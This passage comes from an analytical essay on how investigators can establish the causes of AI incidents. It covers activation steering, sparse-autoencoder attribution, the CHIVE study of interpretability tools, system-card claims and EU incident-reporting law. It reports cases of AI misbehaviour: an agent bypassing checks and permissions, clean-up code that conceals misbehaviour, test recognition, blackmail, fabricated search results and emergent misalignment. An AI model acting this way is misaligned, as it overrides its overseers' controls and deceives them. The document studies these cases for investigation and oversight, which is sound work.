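Researchers can separate these possibilities by intervening on the model's activations. They can steer the model (add or subtract a feature), set a feature to its average value, or copy activations from another run. If the text stays the same and the agent starts to misbehave once a feature is suppressed, the wording cannot explain the change. This is difference-making evidence about a component, and Marchionni and Reijula argue that evidence of mechanisms is generally of this kind. It can still mislead, because a strong intervention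 may disrupt other things the model is doing, so researchers need to compare it with equally strong interventions on random features.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, combined reading and intervening at OpenAI. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on other subjects too. Using prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to acceptable ones, they collected 35 pairs of answers. Their autoencoders typically have about two million features, too many to test one by one, so they first estimated each feature's influence on an answer:

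δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation over many texts. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable, and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. If a feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then δ is 0.6. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer roughly 0.55 times as probable (e^−0.6). The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activation, so it is only a guide to which features to test.

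The researchers then steered models with the 100 features whose δ differed most between misaligned and acceptable answers. Many of these features made the misaligned model behave better or a well-behaved model behave worse. When they steered instead with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models, fewer had these effects. A large difference in activation is therefore a poor guide to what causes the behaviour.

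The same feature ranked first in this study and in a second study, of a model that inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. GPT-5 summarised the passages that most activated the feature as long political argument, but described the text that steering produced as provocative and aggressive. Someone who had read only those passages might have labelled the feature "politics" and missed its effect on the model's output.

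### The CHIVE study

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used CHIVE, an automated four-step procedure, to test whether readings help explain behaviour that nobody had planted in a model.

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
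3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain the code randomNum(10, 2), which produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The code called its inputs "max" and "min", although the first was not a maximum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

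Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. A predictor model then read the transcript and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some conditions it could also use one of the three reading tools up to five times.

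The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
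| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the predictor could use them more often. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success.

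The tools did affect the predictions. Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would make no difference when it had the natural-language autoencoder. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to the readings almost never describing the part of the prompt in question as a cause of the behaviour. The readings usually mentioned both, but both were already in the transcript. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's readings described the causal link for only three.

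Readings could also suggest the wrong cause. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it once the agent changed that default. But the readings at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor put the chance that changing the default would matter at 56% without the readings and 32% with them.

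Karvonen and colleagues discuss the limits of these results in a post about the study. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent something like deceiving a grader more distinctly. The study also does not test steering. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. Finally, the study selected behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain, which favours anyone reading the prompt. Still, an investigator who wants to know which part of a prompt caused an incident faces much the same task, and reading activations added nothing there.

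### Where readings have helped

The same kinds of tools did help in earlier exercises called auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or keep a secret and an auditor tries to discover it. In one game, the secret was a word the model had to avoid saying. One successful strategy was to look for concepts that were active just before the model began its answer but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

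The difference from CHIVE makes sense because the secret word was missing from the transcript, so a reading of the model's activations could add new information. In CHIVE, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was picking it out. Similarly, a blood test for paracetamol is most useful when nobody knows what the patient took. But narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so finding a planted secret does not guarantee finding a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training.

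Readings of a model's activations might also suggest explanations for investigators to test, though Karvonen and colleagues doubt that they are often needed for this. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. For each case, both models had the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, but asking a model for guesses takes little effort, so an investigator should probably do that before examining activations.

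### What system cards claim

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards often use readings from inside the model to interpret worrying behaviour. The cards mostly describe what the model knew or believed, but readers will usually take this as a claim about why it acted. Karvonen and colleagues spell out what the first claim below implies, and the implications of the others follow in the same way.

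| Claim based on readings | What it implies | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw its bypass of permissions as legitimate | It would not have bypassed them if it had seen this as forbidden | Forbid the bypass explicitly |
| It knew that its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour | It would not have written the code if there had been nothing to conceal | Give it the same clean-up task after an honest run |
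| It recognised a test without mentioning it | It would have behaved differently in real use | Suppress the feature, and compare the result with suppressing random features |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on readings from inside a model are only suggestive until someone runs an experiment. They add that most case studies in system cards do not report what a person could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the readings added. Investigators often take readings after the model has acted. A representation of deception found then might be a record of what the model just did rather than an intention that led to it.

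Selective reporting is a further risk. Suppose an investigator looks at readings for 1,000 tokens, and one irrelevant token in 500 produces a striking description by chance. She then has an 86% chance of finding at least one such description. Researchers who search through many outcomes in a clinical trial face the same problem, and the same remedy applies here. The investigator should decide in advance which tokens and features to examine.

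### Three standards for one incident

The coding agent that bypassed an automatic check in 13% of runs is a useful case for comparing standards of proof. It bypassed the check less often when the code contained fewer errors. One possible finding is that the backlog of errors caused the bypass. Another is that the agent knew the user would object.

If investigators had to trace the process inside the model as well as supply behavioural evidence, neither finding would be established, and the developer could not treat even the effect of the errors as known. If they only had to show that a mechanism exists, as Williamson requires, the standard would add almost nothing. The network computes the agent's actions from its text, with some randomness, so when investigators change only the text and the rate of bypassing changes by more than chance would explain, some process in the network must connect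 the two. Showing that a mechanism exists is much harder in medicine, where the correlation might come from a confounder.

Gillies's standard would require the behavioural result and a plausible mechanism, which the agent's remarks about the work involved provide. But plausibility is a poor test of explanations for AI behaviour, because people readily imagine human motives for AI systems. Self-preservation was a plausible explanation of blackmail, yet removing statements about it from the models' reasoning hardly changed the outcome. The true explanation may also be one few people would think of. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained fake defamatory stories about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the stories for a prompt injection, which it had been trained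 to ignore.

Behavioural evidence alone is enough to support the finding about the errors and to identify what the developer should change. It did not settle whether the agent knew that the user would object. A reading of the model's internals could be more useful here than it was in CHIVE, because whether the action was misaligned, in the post's sense, depends on what the agent knew. That knowledge need not have caused the action, so a reading could be evidence of it without showing any causal influence. Investigators would need to take the reading from a point before the bypass, using a tool they had already tested on cases where they knew what the model represented.

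A general requirement for internal evidence would therefore be a mistake. Investigators can re-run the system to establish what in the situation made a difference. To support a claim about what the model knew or wanted, they need evidence that favors it over rival explanations, and they may have to look inside the model to get that evidence.

### Incidents that re-running cannot settle

If an agent does something only once in 10,000 runs, an investigator may never see it again. She can still feed the saved transcript to the same model and read its activations at the moment of the action, even if the websites the agent used no longer exist. But she can also have the model choose its next action again from the same transcript, so the advantage of reading activations is smaller than it seems.

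Different motives can produce the same action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes an exercise with two agents. One has instructions to send money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. The other pays the friend honestly, but researchers then change the address throughout its record, so that both agents appear to have paid the wrong person. The task is to write a report that incriminates only the first. An internal reading might help distinguish them if the first agent represents the payment as theft. But the post also warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one circuit driving an action while another represents disapproval of it, in which case finding the disapproval would not reveal what drove the action.

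Knowing a mechanism might help predict behaviour in untested situations, as it does in medicine. The provocative feature that OpenAI found is a promising example, since it influenced two behaviours that seemed unrelated. In CHIVE, however, the tools did not improve predictions of a new prompt's effect, which is evidence against expecting this benefit from readings alone.

Internal evidence will matter more if models stop showing their reasoning, because investigators rely on that reasoning for their first ideas about a cause. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which other methods cannot yet fully replace. But the tools for examining models' internals did not help in CHIVE's main tests, where the models wrote out no reasoning before they answered,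 so a greater need for internal evidence is not a reason to trust the current tools.

Asking the model is not a substitute for internal evidence either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and their predictions improved considerably. But in a comparison of two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own when it had the same training data. This suggests that the models had learned patterns of behaviour rather than gained access to their own workings.

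### What internal evidence costs

Outsiders can often re-run a commercial model by paying for ordinary access, but they usually cannot see its activations. So if a developer cites activation readings to argue that an incident was harmless, outsiders usually cannot check them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give incident investigators access to the system on request.

Behavioural investigations can be cheap. Each CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Reading activations requires a tool built for the particular model, and Karvonen and colleagues used different autoencoders for Gemma and Qwen.

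Even a successful intervention may not identify a single mechanism. Dupre la Tour and Mossing could reduce misalignment in the same model by intervening on any one of many features. One investigator might blame a feature related to outrage and another a feature related to fraud, and each could cite an experiment in which suppressing that feature reduced misalignment. Both features may contribute, or both may influence a later step that neither investigator has found. A standard that required investigators to identify the mechanism would have to specify how complete their account must be.

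### If medicine accepts opaque drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should not insist on explainable AI, because they have long accepted drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so London thinks careful tests of a system's accuracy matter more than an explanation of its outputs.

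Boge and Mosig reply that a trial can show that an AI system works and still leave doubts about when it will fail. They describe a system that seemed able to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, whose patients had pneumonia more often. Recognising that machine's images could not help the system at other hospitals. Boge and Mosig want an explanation to be a testable hypothesis. If a system highlights the part of an image that led it to diagnose cancer, a laboratory can check whether that tissue contains a tumour.

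The X-ray example supports London more than it first appears to, because testing the system at another hospital would have exposed the problem without any explanation of how the system worked. But such a test has to resemble the conditions of use, which is harder to arrange for an AI agent than for a drug. Aspirin stays the same after its trial, but developers keep changing models and their instructions. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. London's argument is strongest for systems with one narrow task. Boge and Mosig mention a trial with more than 15,000 patients in which AI alerts about heart recordings were associated with fewer deaths, and a hospital could reasonably use that system without understanding it. An agent that writes code and sends emails will meet situations unlike any in its tests, where past success is weaker evidence.

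The comparison with drugs supports a more limited conclusion about incidents. Investigators may accept that an instruction caused an action without tracing how, just as doctors accepted that ether made patients unconscious without knowing how. They should not infer that removing the instruction will make the system safe.

### What reporting law asks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to health or property. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately after establishing "a causal link" between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

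The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the causal link as difference-making in a single case. A malfunction is causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link may be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The test does not cover how the system produced its output. If the test applied to drugs, the 70% chance that ramipril caused Anna's cough would satisfy it.

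This low threshold suits a duty to report, because waiting for an established cause would delay warnings. After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action, and for that it needs to know why the system failed. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. Re-running a saved copy should comply with this rule, since it leaves the original unchanged.

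It is unclear whether the duty has any practical effect yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The delay does not directly cover Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but it does cover the rules that define a high-risk system.

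Many agents that write code or run errands may never count as high-risk. Latham & Watkins point out that the draft guidance does not cover the Act's separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

Under the amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it receives the incident reports for those that are high-risk. The Office can order companies to keep data, give it access to their systems and explain those systems. The text does not specify whether an explanation must include evidence from inside the model.
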